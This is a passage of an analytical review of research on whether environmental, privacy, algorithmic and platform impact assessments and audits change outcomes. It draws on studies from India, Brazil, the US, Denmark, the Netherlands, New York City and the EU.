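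Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly in the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with the new arrangement. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also explain part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations,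 though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that those readings were genuine.

In this randomised trial, more truthful reports led to less harm. Plants responded because the regulator could penalise them. It had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial, and it kept its harshest penalties for the plants furthest over the limit, which were the ones that cleaned up. Under a purely procedural duty, an honest report would not expose a plant to such penalties.

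Auditors' work improved in the Gujarat trial when back-checkers partly reassessed the same facts, although Sagan's argument about shirking implies that a second check would reduce the auditors' effort. The work probably improved because the back-checkers took their own measurements and the auditors had something to lose if the two disagreed. Neither condition holds when an agency copies one assessment into another.

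Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the back-checks. Two non-random comparisons offer some hints. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently back-checked also reported more accurately at plants still under the old arrangement. Duflo and colleagues call the evidence on back-checks tentative. They also doubt that some parts of the package would work alone, since a flat fee does little if the plant can still choose a friendly auditor.

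The regulator was persuaded and in 2015 issued new guidelines that required random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Applying the idea to impact assessments would be harder because an EIA predicts the effects of a project that has not been built. A second auditor can re-measure a chimney's smoke a week after the first. For a planned road, a back-checker could repeat the survey of bats in a wood, but could not check the forecast of how traffic will affect them until the road is open and can no longer be moved.

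### Assessments that officials overruled

An honest and competent assessment still needs someone to act on it. Costa, Szerman and Assuncao (2025), in *The environmental costs of political interference*, studied ten hydroelectric plants built in the Brazilian Amazon using synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences. It combines several undeveloped sites into a composite whose forest loss closely matched that around the dam before construction. Any later gap in forest loss between the two is the estimated effect of the dam.

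The ten plants accounted for 13% of the forest loss within 50 kilometres of their sites. The estimate in the preprint by Costa and colleagues was 21%, so the exact share is uncertain. Four plants caused all of the additional loss, and at least three of those four received construction licences against technical advice. The plants that the environmental agency's specialists had cleared had negligible effects.

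The specialists seem to have been able to tell destructive dams from tolerable ones before construction, but it is less clear that their assessments reduced deforestation. The plants they judged acceptable may have been in places where a dam would have done little damage anyway, in which case the assessments sorted the projects correctly but did not improve them. Following the specialists' advice on the other plants would have reduced harm, but officials did not follow it. With only ten plants, one or two different cases could also have changed these findings.

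A further assessment of the bad dams would probably have achieved little, because the flaw was already on record. Another warning would have helped only if it came from someone officials found harder to ignore.

*Understanding Regulatory Cost and Effectiveness* (Pande and Sudarshan, 2017), an earlier study of India's clearance process, found that it was stricter with mines that posed a larger environmental risk, as it should be, but also favoured mines in politically aligned areas. Almost all of the mines eventually got clearance.

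### What due diligence cost French companies

France's 2017 vigilance law offers a natural experiment on human rights due diligence because it applies only to companies above a certain size. Bernhard Reinsberg and Christoph Steinert used data on more than 11,000 French firms to compare those just above the thresholds with those just below, over time. The University of Zurich's *Economic Success and Ethical Supply Chains Not Mutually Exclusive* reports that they found no evidence that the law reduced profits or revenue. Companies had some higher costs as they adjusted before the law took effect. Afterwards, they were no less likely to join voluntary schemes such as the UN Global Compact.

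University of Glasgow's *The French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2025) presents this as an answer to business groups that predicted crippling costs, and it is a fair answer. Showing that the law cost companies little would take more evidence, because a company with more than 5,000 employees could spend millions on a vigilance plan without any visible change in its profits, which vary by far more than that from year to year for other reasons.

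The larger gap is that profits measure what the law costs companies, while its purpose is to protect people in mines and garment factories. A company whose profits are unaffected may have found an inexpensive way to make its suppliers safer, or it may have written a plan and changed nothing at its suppliers. To tell these apart, researchers would need injury rates or wages at the suppliers of companies above and below the threshold, which are much harder to get than French company accounts.

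### What comparison groups leave out

None of these studies compares projects that faced one legally required assessment with similar projects that faced two. The Indian hearings and the Gujarat back-checks come closest. The hearings gave more people a chance to comment on the company's own report, and Pande and Sudarshan did not detect a benefit. The back-checks produced new measurements by someone the plant had not hired, and were part of a package of changes that reduced pollution. These results fit the argument that independent evidence is more useful than another review of the same evidence. They don't establish it, because the hearings study had little statistical power and the back-checks were introduced alongside other changes.

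Such comparisons are scarce because, where the law requires an EIA for every motorway, there is no motorway without one to compare against. Researchers therefore compare projects just above and just below the size threshold for an assessment. Those above it are the smallest projects the law covers, so a finding about 20-hectare mines may not hold for a dam. Developers near the threshold also have the strongest reason to adjust their plans to avoid an assessment, which can spoil the comparison.

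Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose hearings prevent one catastrophic spill in every hundred mines, which could justify the cost of all hundred hearings. Among the 68 mines below 25 hectares in the Indian study, we would expect hearings to prevent fewer than one spill. A prevented spill would not show up in average river pollution, and the study would report no significant effect. Studies of this kind are better suited to frequent, moderate harms that a satellite or a chimney probe can measure.

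A better test of hearings may now be possible. In September 2025 India's environment ministry exempted mines for atomic, critical and strategic minerals, including lithium and rare earths, from public consultation, according to SCC Online's *India mining policy*. Expert committees still review these projects. Researchers could compare the exempt mines with mines for other minerals, which still have to hold hearings, before and after the exemption. Companies can't change which mineral is in the ground, so this exemption is harder to game than one based on lease size, where a company can qualify by redrawing its lease to 4.9 hectares.

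## Projects followed from first draft to outcome

Researchers can also study an assessment without a comparison group, by following a project through the process and recording what changes. US environmental impact statements (EISs) suit this approach because the agency publishes a draft, takes comments, publishes a final version and then records its decision. Researchers might find, for example, that the draft favoured a road through a wood but the agency chose a route around it. The method works even for dams and motorways, which always need an assessment and so leave no unassessed projects to compare. But projects change for many reasons, such as a fall in the oil price or a demand under another law, and the documents rarely show which of them mattered.

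### Changes that agencies credit to the public

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 EIS processes spanning 22 years. It looked for changes to the alternatives, the mitigation plan and the preferred alternative (the option the agency favours), and noted whether the agency gave public comments as the reason.

| What the agency changed | EISs with a change | Changes credited to comments |
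|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| Mitigation plan | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| Preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

The percentages in the paper's abstract do not all fit these counts. The abstract gives 11% for comments leading to a new preferred alternative, but 21 of 104 is 20%. It also gives 62% for comments leading to any substantive change, less than the 64% it gives for changes to alternatives alone. Stava and colleagues may have used a narrower definition for some of these figures.

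The gap between 11% and 20% matters more than whether the overall figure is 62% or 64%, because a new preferred alternative is the clearest sign that a decision changed. An agency can revise an alternative and then reject it, which does not change the project. On these figures, comments may have changed what the agency wanted to do in between one in nine and one in five EISs. That is still a substantial effect for a duty that only requires agencies to study and disclose.

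These findings depend on the agencies' own explanations. An agency has to respond to comments, and for most of these 22 years a court could cancel its approval over a bad review, so crediting the public was an easy way to look responsive. In the last two rows, agencies credited comments for every change, which is a little suspicious. We would expect the agencies' own engineers to have prompted at least a few of the revisions to the 45 mitigation plans. Agencies gave some other reason or none for nine of the changes to alternatives, so they didn't credit comments automatically. But they probably credited comments for some changes they wanted anyway, which makes the public look more influential than it was. If half of the 69 credited changes would have happened regardless, comments changed the alternatives in 32% of EISs instead of 64%.

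In an opinion piece for the *Arizona Daily Star*, Stava, Emerson and colleagues went further, writing that public input helps government make better decisions and reduces unnecessary environmental damage. The counts do not establish that, because commenters can ask for weaker protection as well as stronger, and researchers have found that commenters skew towards business interests.

### Statements that kept the same emphasis

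Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, used a different measure and found almost no change. They studied 27 water and energy projects in California for which they could get the draft, the public comments and the final EIS. They trained a neural network to label each sentence as being about water, air, biodiversity, habitat, scenery, social and cultural resources, or climate. They reasoned that if an agency took comments about fish seriously, the final version should devote a larger share of its text to biodiversity.

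The comments often focused on different topics from the drafts, but the final versions covered each topic in roughly the same proportion as before. The median EIS grew by 23 pages, and none of the shifts between topics was statistically significant. Almost all of these documents had to satisfy both NEPA and California's environmental review law, so the state's additional rules on public participation did not produce a visible shift either.

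These results can both be right. Suppose a draft routes a power line through a wood with rare bats, and the final version moves it 300 metres away. The text about harming bats becomes text about avoiding that harm, so biodiversity keeps the same share of the document. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss an agency reversing its conclusion about a species, although they saw no major reversals in the cases they read themselves. They also measured only the main text, not the appendix where agencies answer comments. Their method therefore probably understates the influence of comments, while relying on agencies' explanations overstates it.

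An agency can also ignore most comments and still change a project because of one. Ulibarri and colleagues cite Eckerd (2014), who found that agencies gave more than half of comments only minimal acknowledgement. They also cite Hansen and colleagues (2013), who found that the EIS document had little effect on final decisions but that the working group formed to prepare it influenced them. That fits the argument that an assessment works partly by bringing new specialists into an agency. If so, comparing two versions of the text is a poor way to look for the assessment's effects.

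### Changes made before the first draft

A project can also change before there is a draft to compare. *EIA as Regulation* (Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen, 2005), an evaluation of Danish experience with EIA, found that developers modified about half of the projects before formally applying. Over 90% of the projects changed during the formal process, but most of those changes were minor. The 90% figure means little by itself because it counts a replanted hedge the same as a rerouted motorway. The study also found that the range of environmental concerns narrowed as the process went on, which is another reason to look at the early stages.

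Larsen, Kørnøv and Christensen (2018) report in *The mitigation hierarchy upside down* that Danish planners reserved land for a high-voltage power line in 1980 and analysed seven proposed routes in 1995–96, but the EIA report did not appear until 2000. Someone comparing that report with the finished line would miss any damage the planners avoided by rejecting the other six routes.

Ruple and Capone measured early changes more precisely by using the existing rules as their starting point. The US Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages more land than any other federal agency, writes regional plans that determine where companies may drill and where people may drive. Each revised plan needs an EIS. For *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* (2016), they recorded the rules at four points for 16 plans in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming. The averages, in thousands of acres per plan, were:

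| Land covered by each rule | Old plan | Draft EIS | Final EIS | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to off-road driving anywhere | 616 | 208 | 206 | 206 |
| Open to drilling on standard terms | 568 | 474 | 401 | 421 |
| Open to drilling, but with no surface works | 210 | 310 | 358 | 359 |
| Closed to drilling | 172 | 218 | 244 | 245 |

More than 99% of the reduction in off-road driving came before the public saw a draft. A study that compared only drafts with final versions would have concluded that the assessment had almost no effect on off-road driving. The drilling rules changed both before and after the draft was published. Compared with the final EIS, the decision reopened about 20,000 acres per plan to drilling on standard terms.

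It is less clear that the EIS caused the changes made before the draft. BLM was revising these plans anyway, so they would have changed even without an EIS. In the 1970s, presidents had also ordered agencies to designate where off-road vehicles could go. The effect of the EIS therefore includes some of these early changes, but not all of them.

Some caution about the statistics is also warranted because Ruple and Capone tested 14 measures without adjusting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. Only the off-road result would remain significant under the strictest common adjustment. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped fund the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

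### Tighter rules and fewer wells

Stricter environmental protections don't necessarily mean less drilling. During these revisions, BLM's forecasts rose by 2% for wells and 8% for oil and gas jobs, though neither change was statistically significant. Ruple and Capone see this as evidence that environmental protection did not reduce employment. They give two explanations. Companies increasingly drill sideways from a shared site, which lets them reach oil under protected land without building on it. Existing leases also keep their old terms, and companies had already leased most of the promising land.

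Only the first explanation is good news for the environment. If the new restrictions mostly apply to land nobody wanted to drill, they protect much less than the acreage suggests.

Plans for particular oil and gas fields provide a better test, because they cover wells that a company intends to drill. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, found that the expected environmental impacts of such projects fell substantially, mostly between the draft and final EIS. For several EISs, agencies responded to public comments by developing options with sideways drilling and shared well sites. Impacts fell more when agencies considered more alternatives, although they may also do so for projects that already face strong opposition.

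The timing differs from that of the land plans, probably because a company writes the first proposal for an oil field. BLM's draft of its own land plan already includes what its staff have learned, whereas the draft EIS for an oil field starts from what the company asked for. The fall from proposal to decision may also overstate how much the assessment achieved, because a company that expects to negotiate may ask for more wells or wider roads than it needs and then give up the excess.

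These two sets of EISs also suggest that a later assessment can change things an earlier one did not, even when both cover the same land and industry. The land plans left air pollution almost unchanged. In the EISs for particular fields, expected emissions of nitrogen oxides and of both sizes of airborne particle that Ruple and Capone measured fell by 23% or more. This makes sense because a regional plan can keep wells out of a valley but cannot specify the engines for a drilling site that nobody has designed yet. The two studies did not match each oil field with its own regional plan, however, so their reductions can't be added together.

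Other laws may explain some of the improvement. For example, BLM may have restricted drilling near a rare bird because the Endangered Species Act required it to protect the bird, in which case the EIS merely recorded the restriction. Ruple and Capone suspect this Act shaped the land plans considerably. They argue that such outside factors cannot account for all of the reductions in the oil and gas projects, but a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate NEPA's share. If other laws caused part of the improvement, the comparison overstates NEPA's effect. Overlapping laws may still be useful, because a second law that gives an authority the power to refuse might make the first law's findings matter.

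### Reusing an old assessment instead of writing a new one

In 2005, Congress allowed BLM to approve some new wells without a further assessment if drilling in that area was foreseen in an earlier plan or assessment. Capone and Ruple (2017), in *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions*, compared 77 of these approvals with 82 short environmental assessments, all from one BLM office in Wyoming between 2011 and 2014. The office had based each of the 77 approvals on at least one earlier assessment of the site, so the comparison comes close to testing whether a new assessment adds anything when an old one already covers the area.

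Wells that relied on an old assessment disturbed an average of 8.31 acres each, compared with 4.45 acres for wells with a new one. Roads accounted for much of the difference, at 3.34 acres per well against 1.71. Capone and Ruple attribute the difference to new assessments making companies plan several wells together, so that the wells can share roads and storage tanks. The true gap may be larger, because 43% of the approvals without a new assessment left out facilities such as pipelines or power lines that the wells might need later.

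The two groups of projects were not alike, however. Approvals that relied on an old assessment covered an average of 3.6 wells, while new assessments covered 11.7, and a larger project can spread the cost and area of a road over more wells with or without a new assessment. BLM offices also tend to choose the fuller process for controversial projects, where a company may already be taking more care. On the other hand, the approvals without a new assessment were for fields where companies had already drilled, which should have needed fewer new roads. The difference in outcomes narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055), so it suggests that a new assessment may have value but doesn't establish it.

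Capone and Ruple also report 2.70 acres per well for 13 projects with a full EIS. This figure is harder to use because those projects averaged about 3,600 wells each and came from four states. The numbers are also inconsistent, since the paper gives a total of about 23,400 acres for all 13 projects but a maximum of 55,150 acres for a single one.

The same office used another exemption for wells that disturb less than five acres. Ten of its 15 such approvals left out some facilities, and five of those ten already disturbed more than four acres, so a pipeline could have pushed those five over the limit. The incentive resembles the one that led Indian mining companies to split their leases, though Capone and Ruple do not accuse these companies of leaving out facilities deliberately.

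### Consultation and licensing in Brazil

Brazil requires separate environmental licences for planning, construction and operation. The licensing agency can set conditions on one licence that the developer must meet before getting the next (Hochstetler, 2017, *Environmental impact assessment*). In principle this system is stronger than NEPA's, because a developer who breaks a promise risks having a finished dam it cannot operate.

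The evidence that consultation changes projects is nevertheless weak. Rebecca Abers examined six routine infrastructure projects and found that officials spent most of the consultations presenting the project. They answered questions in technical language or dismissed them, and she found little evidence that local people had influenced the outcome. At the hearings on Belo Monte, a huge dam in the Amazon, 4,417 participants asked 682 questions over 30 hours. The dam still severely affected indigenous people and other forest communities. These cases show that a long, well-attended hearing can leave the main decision in place, but seven projects are not a representative sample, and Hochstetler's article reviews such cases without measuring how each project changed.

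Part of the reason is that licensing officials and local people want different things from licensing. Hochstetler reports that the federal licensing agency, Ibama, sees it as a way to improve a project, while many activists want it to determine whether the project should be built at all. Licence conditions can require a fish ladder at a badly sited dam but can't change the dam's location. This may be why the Amazon dams licensed against specialists' advice did so much damage to the surrounding forest.

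Opposition can still influence later projects. According to Hochstetler, decades of resistance to Brazilian dams forced planners to design new dams much more carefully than earlier ones. A study of any single dam would not show this, because the developer would have made the improvements before proposing it.

Regulators can also deliberately encourage early improvements. Under a 2014 Brazilian resolution, wind farms could get a licence faster if they had the community's consent and avoided dunes and protected areas. If a developer picks a better site in order to qualify, the licensing system has changed the project, but the developer doesn't have to mention the rejected site in the application.

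### Projects that never enter the sample

Most of the American evidence comes from full EISs, which account for only about 1% of NEPA decisions, according to Ruple, Pleune and Heiny in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*. EISs usually cover the largest and most disputed projects, with the most public comments, specialist staff and lawyers. A typical short assessment probably changes a project less, so applying the EIS results to all NEPA reviews would overstate the law's average effect.

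The focus on full EISs also misses some of the law's effects. The samples exclude projects whose impacts an agency reduced enough to avoid needing an EIS, as well as many projects that an agency or company abandoned partway through. Ulibarri and colleagues needed a final EIS for each project, and Ruple and Capone needed a decision for each land plan. Neither study could therefore have counted a dam cancelled after a highly critical draft, though that would be about the largest change possible. Both omissions lead the studies to understate the total effect of assessments.

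Agencies also wrote these EISs before the retrenchment of NEPA began in 2025. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) calls it the most consequential in the law's history. Agencies may now be less willing to revise a preferred alternative.

### What happens after approval

An assessment reduces harm only if the developer carries out the measures it promised and those measures work. To find out what developers promise, Larsen and colleagues read 67 Danish EIA reports from 1991 to 2014 on roads, railways, pipelines and other infrastructure. Every report included at least one measure to protect nature, and one had 98.

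Planners are supposed to avoid damage first, then minimise it, then repair it, and compensate for it only as a last resort. In the Danish reports, measures to minimise damage were the most common, followed by compensation. Developers often compensated by creating habitat elsewhere to replace what they destroyed, and compensation became more common after 2000. Larsen and colleagues counted relatively few measures to avoid damage altogether, partly because they did not treat the comparison of alternative routes as a mitigation measure and could not see damage that planners had avoided earlier. Even so, practitioners at a workshop the researchers held described replacement habitat as standard in many large projects.

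About 80% of the measures, such as building a wildlife tunnel, were to be carried out during construction, although about 65% were meant to limit harm that would occur once the road or railway was in use. A tunnel can work for decades with some maintenance, but mowing a meadow every summer requires continued funding. Practitioners told Larsen and colleagues that developers rarely carried out such ongoing management, even when the EIA report had committed them to it. On one motorway, the project manager said the maintenance department did not want the extra work.

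The wording of the promised measures made them easy to drop. Only six of the 67 reports named who was responsible for carrying out the measures, and only a quarter of the measures had a deadline. Most were written as things that "must" or "will" happen, which is little help to a contractor who doesn't know whose job they are. After approval, the project passes to engineers and builders who may know nothing about nature protection and may never have met the people who wrote the assessment.

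Larsen and colleagues followed two completed projects, the motorway and the power line, to see what became of the promised measures. Two projects can show how a promised measure ends up not being carried out, but they are too few to estimate how often that happens.

Finding out whether the measures worked is harder still. Suppose an EIA predicts that a new road will kill 200 toads a year, or 20 if the developer builds tunnels under it. A later count of 15 dead toads could mean that the tunnels worked as predicted, or that construction drained the toads' pond and left few to cross the road. To tell which, an auditor would need counts of living toads before and after construction, and preferably counts at a similar pond with no road nearby.

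Many predictions are too vague to test even that well. Some of the Danish measures aimed to protect "small animals" or "wildlife", which is so broad that no count could show the measure had failed. Audits can only cover specific predictions about monitored projects, and developers who make such predictions and pay for monitoring are probably more careful than average. Audits are therefore likely to make assessments look more accurate than they are. Denmark did very little monitoring of infrastructure projects before 2014, when a new EU directive introduced monitoring requirements.

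Authorities approve projects assuming that the promised mitigation measures will work. *Environmental impact assessments around the world do not meet scientific standards* reviews assessment reports from several countries and finds that they often presented mitigation as effective without evidence. In some cases, it was unclear whether anyone would carry it out.

This is a likely source of shared error when assessments overlap. If the road's EIA includes an estimate that the tunnels will save 180 toads a year, and a separate assessment for a nearby protected nature site uses the same figure, both authorities will approve the road for the same untested reason. A count of toads at an existing tunnel would be more useful to them than a second report. Licensing in stages, as in Brazil, would also let an official check that the tunnels have been built before the road opens, but not whether toads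 will use them.

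## Audits of the assessment documents

Much of the evidence on impact assessments for privacy, algorithms, online platforms and supply chains comes from reviews that check whether organisations completed their assessments and what those assessments contain. Such reviews are much quicker than following a project from first draft to outcome, which takes years. They can show that an organisation ignored the law or left out much of what it requires, but they are weaker evidence about whether the assessments changed anything.

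The quality of an assessment document may not show whether the assessment changed the project. For example, a city's data protection officer might object at an early meeting to using health records to sort housing-benefit claims, and the project team might drop them. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that the team writes months later may cover health data in a single line, and a reviewer would probably call it thin. Another city might pay a consultant for an 80-page DPIA after signing the contract with the supplier, which would impress the reviewer without changing the project.

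The quality of a document is still some evidence of whether the assessment changed the project, because people who examine a project closely probably write better reports about it. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 assessments change a project, and good documents come from 60% of those 30 and 40% of the other 70. That makes 46 good documents, of which 18 (39%) come from assessments that changed a project, and 54 poor ones, of which 12 (22%) do. Reading the document would therefore move the estimated chance of a real change from 30% to either 39% or 22%, which is useful but far from proof in either direction.

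### Privacy research with little to count

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how organisations use privacy impact assessments in practice, including the DPIAs that the GDPR requires. It covers 45 of an initial 746 publications from a search of four databases in November 2023. It excludes papers that only proposed a method or tried one on a made-up case.

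Only four of the 45 studies reviewed by Iwaya and colleagues were quantitative. The review also appraised 28 qualitative studies and found weaknesses in their methods. Researchers disagree on how common these assessments are. Some describe them as widespread, while others found that many practitioners had never heard of them and that few developers of mobile health apps had done one. Iwaya and colleagues conclude that evidence of effectiveness is scarce, but this does not show that the assessments fail.

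Secrecy is probably part of the reason, since most DPIAs never leave the organisation that wrote them. Government auditors have better access.

### Missing assessments in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. The full Dutch text, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, gives the breakdown for the 287 systems that were in use or on trial:

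| Did the organisation assess the risks? | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Does not know | 74 | 26% |

The "more than half" figure therefore combines "no" and "does not know" answers. If the other answers were accurate, the share of systems without an assessment was between 28% and 54%. But the auditors relied on what the organisations told them and did not check any of the 132 assessments, some of which were only quick scans.

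Not every missing assessment was a breach of the law. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply, and some of the systems were early pilots that the organisations planned to assess before putting them into service.

Most of the assessments the organisations had done were DPIAs or similar privacy assessments. Some organisations said they had not assessed a system, or did not know whether anyone had, because it used only public information or no personal data. That reasoning makes sense under a privacy law, but a system that ranks bridges for inspection could miss a dangerous one without using any personal data. A second assessment with a different scope would fill that gap.

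The organisations named about two dozen methods they could choose from, including a human rights assessment for algorithms, several checklists and a shortened DPIA. No single method applied across the whole government, and many organisations were unsure when an assessment was good enough. One complained that developers spent so much time accounting for their work that it could become paralysing.

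The organisations also had a reason to rate their systems as harmless, because the AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. They rated 155 of the 287 systems as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and had no rating for the other 42. Three organisations that used AI to compare fingerprints put it in three different categories. Nobody had checked whether these ratings were right, though all three could be, since the category depends on what the system is for.

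The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) reports that the Dutch government had not done mandatory risk assessments for two-thirds of its main cloud services. Ministries did not know what type of cloud they were using for 26% of the 1,588 services they reported. Another legal duty to assess the same services would probably achieve little until somebody enforces the existing one.

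### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have the tools tested every year by an independent auditor. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different races and sexes. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. These duties are procedural. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with bad results may keep using the tool. The bias audit is much narrower than most impact assessments, but researchers have studied it unusually closely.

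For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers, as if they were applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Both numbers are low for a city with many large employers, since surveys suggest that automated hiring tools are common.

A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its output decides the matter alone, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a manager's. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, have decided that its tool is out of scope, or have done an audit and withheld it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance"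 for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The law also overlaps awkwardly with federal discrimination law. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose an audit shows that a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.7. If the employer publishes the audit, it may give evidence to people who want to sue it. If it does not, the city can fine it up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues note that this can be much less than the cost of a discrimination case.

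Employers with bad results therefore have a reason not to publish them, which may be why nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, though the tools may also have been fair. Nobody outside the companies can compare the published audits with the unpublished ones. If employers did withhold bad results, the second law made the first one less informative, which is the opposite of what supporters of overlapping laws usually expect.

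For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

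In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Those ratios came from 13 distinct reports, so the remaining 4%, about 15 ratios, average slightly more than one per report.

The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds like these and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that this case is unrealistic. When they assumed that the missing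 applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some auditors used invented data instead of real applicants' records. The law allows this "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the scores. Random scores will be about the same for every group, so a test like that can reveal almost nothing about the tool.

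JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools supplied by HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these reports probably included results from the same calculations. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers in this way. But a reader might assume that four auditors had run separate tests and reached similar results, when any mistake in the pooled data would appear in all four reports. An employer's own cut-off score could also produce a bias that the pooled figures do not show.

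In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The Comptroller's auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city's consumer and worker protection department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

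City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 cases of possible non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. This comes close to the overlap test described earlier, which measures how many of one checker's misses another checker catches, and here the second check caught many. However, some of the 17 cases may be lawful, and the state auditors may have read the law more strictly. They were also looking for missing or defective paperwork, so even a correct count would not show how many applicants a biased tool had rejected.

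### Three rounds of platform reports

Large online platforms must publish their yearly systemic risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so outsiders can compare one year's report with the next. Two of the reviews come from research and advocacy groups that concentrate on technology and rights: the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) and ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. A third is by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), in *From First to Second Iteration*. The official overview comes from the European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the European Commission. The reviewers asked different questions:

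| Reviewer | Reports covered | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Knight-Georgetown Institute | 19 services, first published round | Attention to platform design, use of data and metrics, access for researchers |
| Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy | 7 services, second published round | Four benchmarks on public debate and elections, each with a five-step scale |
| ECNL | 5 platforms, three rounds (2023–2025) | Its own earlier recommendations on fundamental rights |
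| European Board for Digital Services | 25 services, February 2025 to February 2026 | None; it summarises risks and measures |

The Knight-Georgetown Institute was the most positive, calling the first round an important step forward because major platforms had never before reported on how their services might contribute to such risks in the EU. But it also found that the platforms mostly blamed harmful user content and paid little attention to their own design choices.

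TikTok's first report, for example, presents a tool that lets children and parents limit daily screen time. Neither the report nor the outside audit evaluates whether the tool works. Documents from a US court case show that TikTok staff expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. A reviewer who only counted safety measures would have given TikTok credit for this tool.

A year later, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy saw little progress. Of the 20 ratings they gave, four per company, twelve were "weak", seven were "limited" and one was "very weak". Meta received the "very weak" rating because outsiders could not tell from its reports whether its safeguards worked. ECNL compared three rounds of reports and found much the same. The reports had become easier to read, and four of the five platforms now have a section on fundamental rights, but the content had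 not meaningfully improved. TikTok, for instance, rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without showing how it reached that rating.

The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it looks because all three want platforms to disclose more and cite some of the same earlier reviews, so they could share blind spots. They also chose their own criteria, and a report can fail a campaigner's benchmark and still satisfy the law. Their examples are more persuasive than their ratings because anyone can look up the examples.

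ECNL's best example comes from comparing the platforms' risk assessments with other figures they publish. ECNL found that neither YouTube's nor TikTok's assessment really discussed how often the platform reversed moderation decisions after users complained. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 decisions that users complained about, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the items in over 3 million complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. Both TikTok figures could be right. If TikTok removed 100 million items and 2% of the removals were mistakes, those 2 million mistakes would be more than enough to explain 1.3 million successful complaints. But that many wrongful removals would also seriously affect free expression.

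Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy also complain that Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram are near-identical, and they doubt that the company looked at each service separately. ECNL quotes a passage about moderation from each 2025 report, and the two are practically word for word the same apart from the name of the service. Some repetition is reasonable, since one company runs both services and may moderate them in the same way. Meta also gave the two services somewhat different risk scores in its 2024 reports, according to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026). The shared wording therefore does not prove that Meta skipped the second analysis, but it makes it hard for readers to find out what is different about Instagram, such as its young users and its political influencers.

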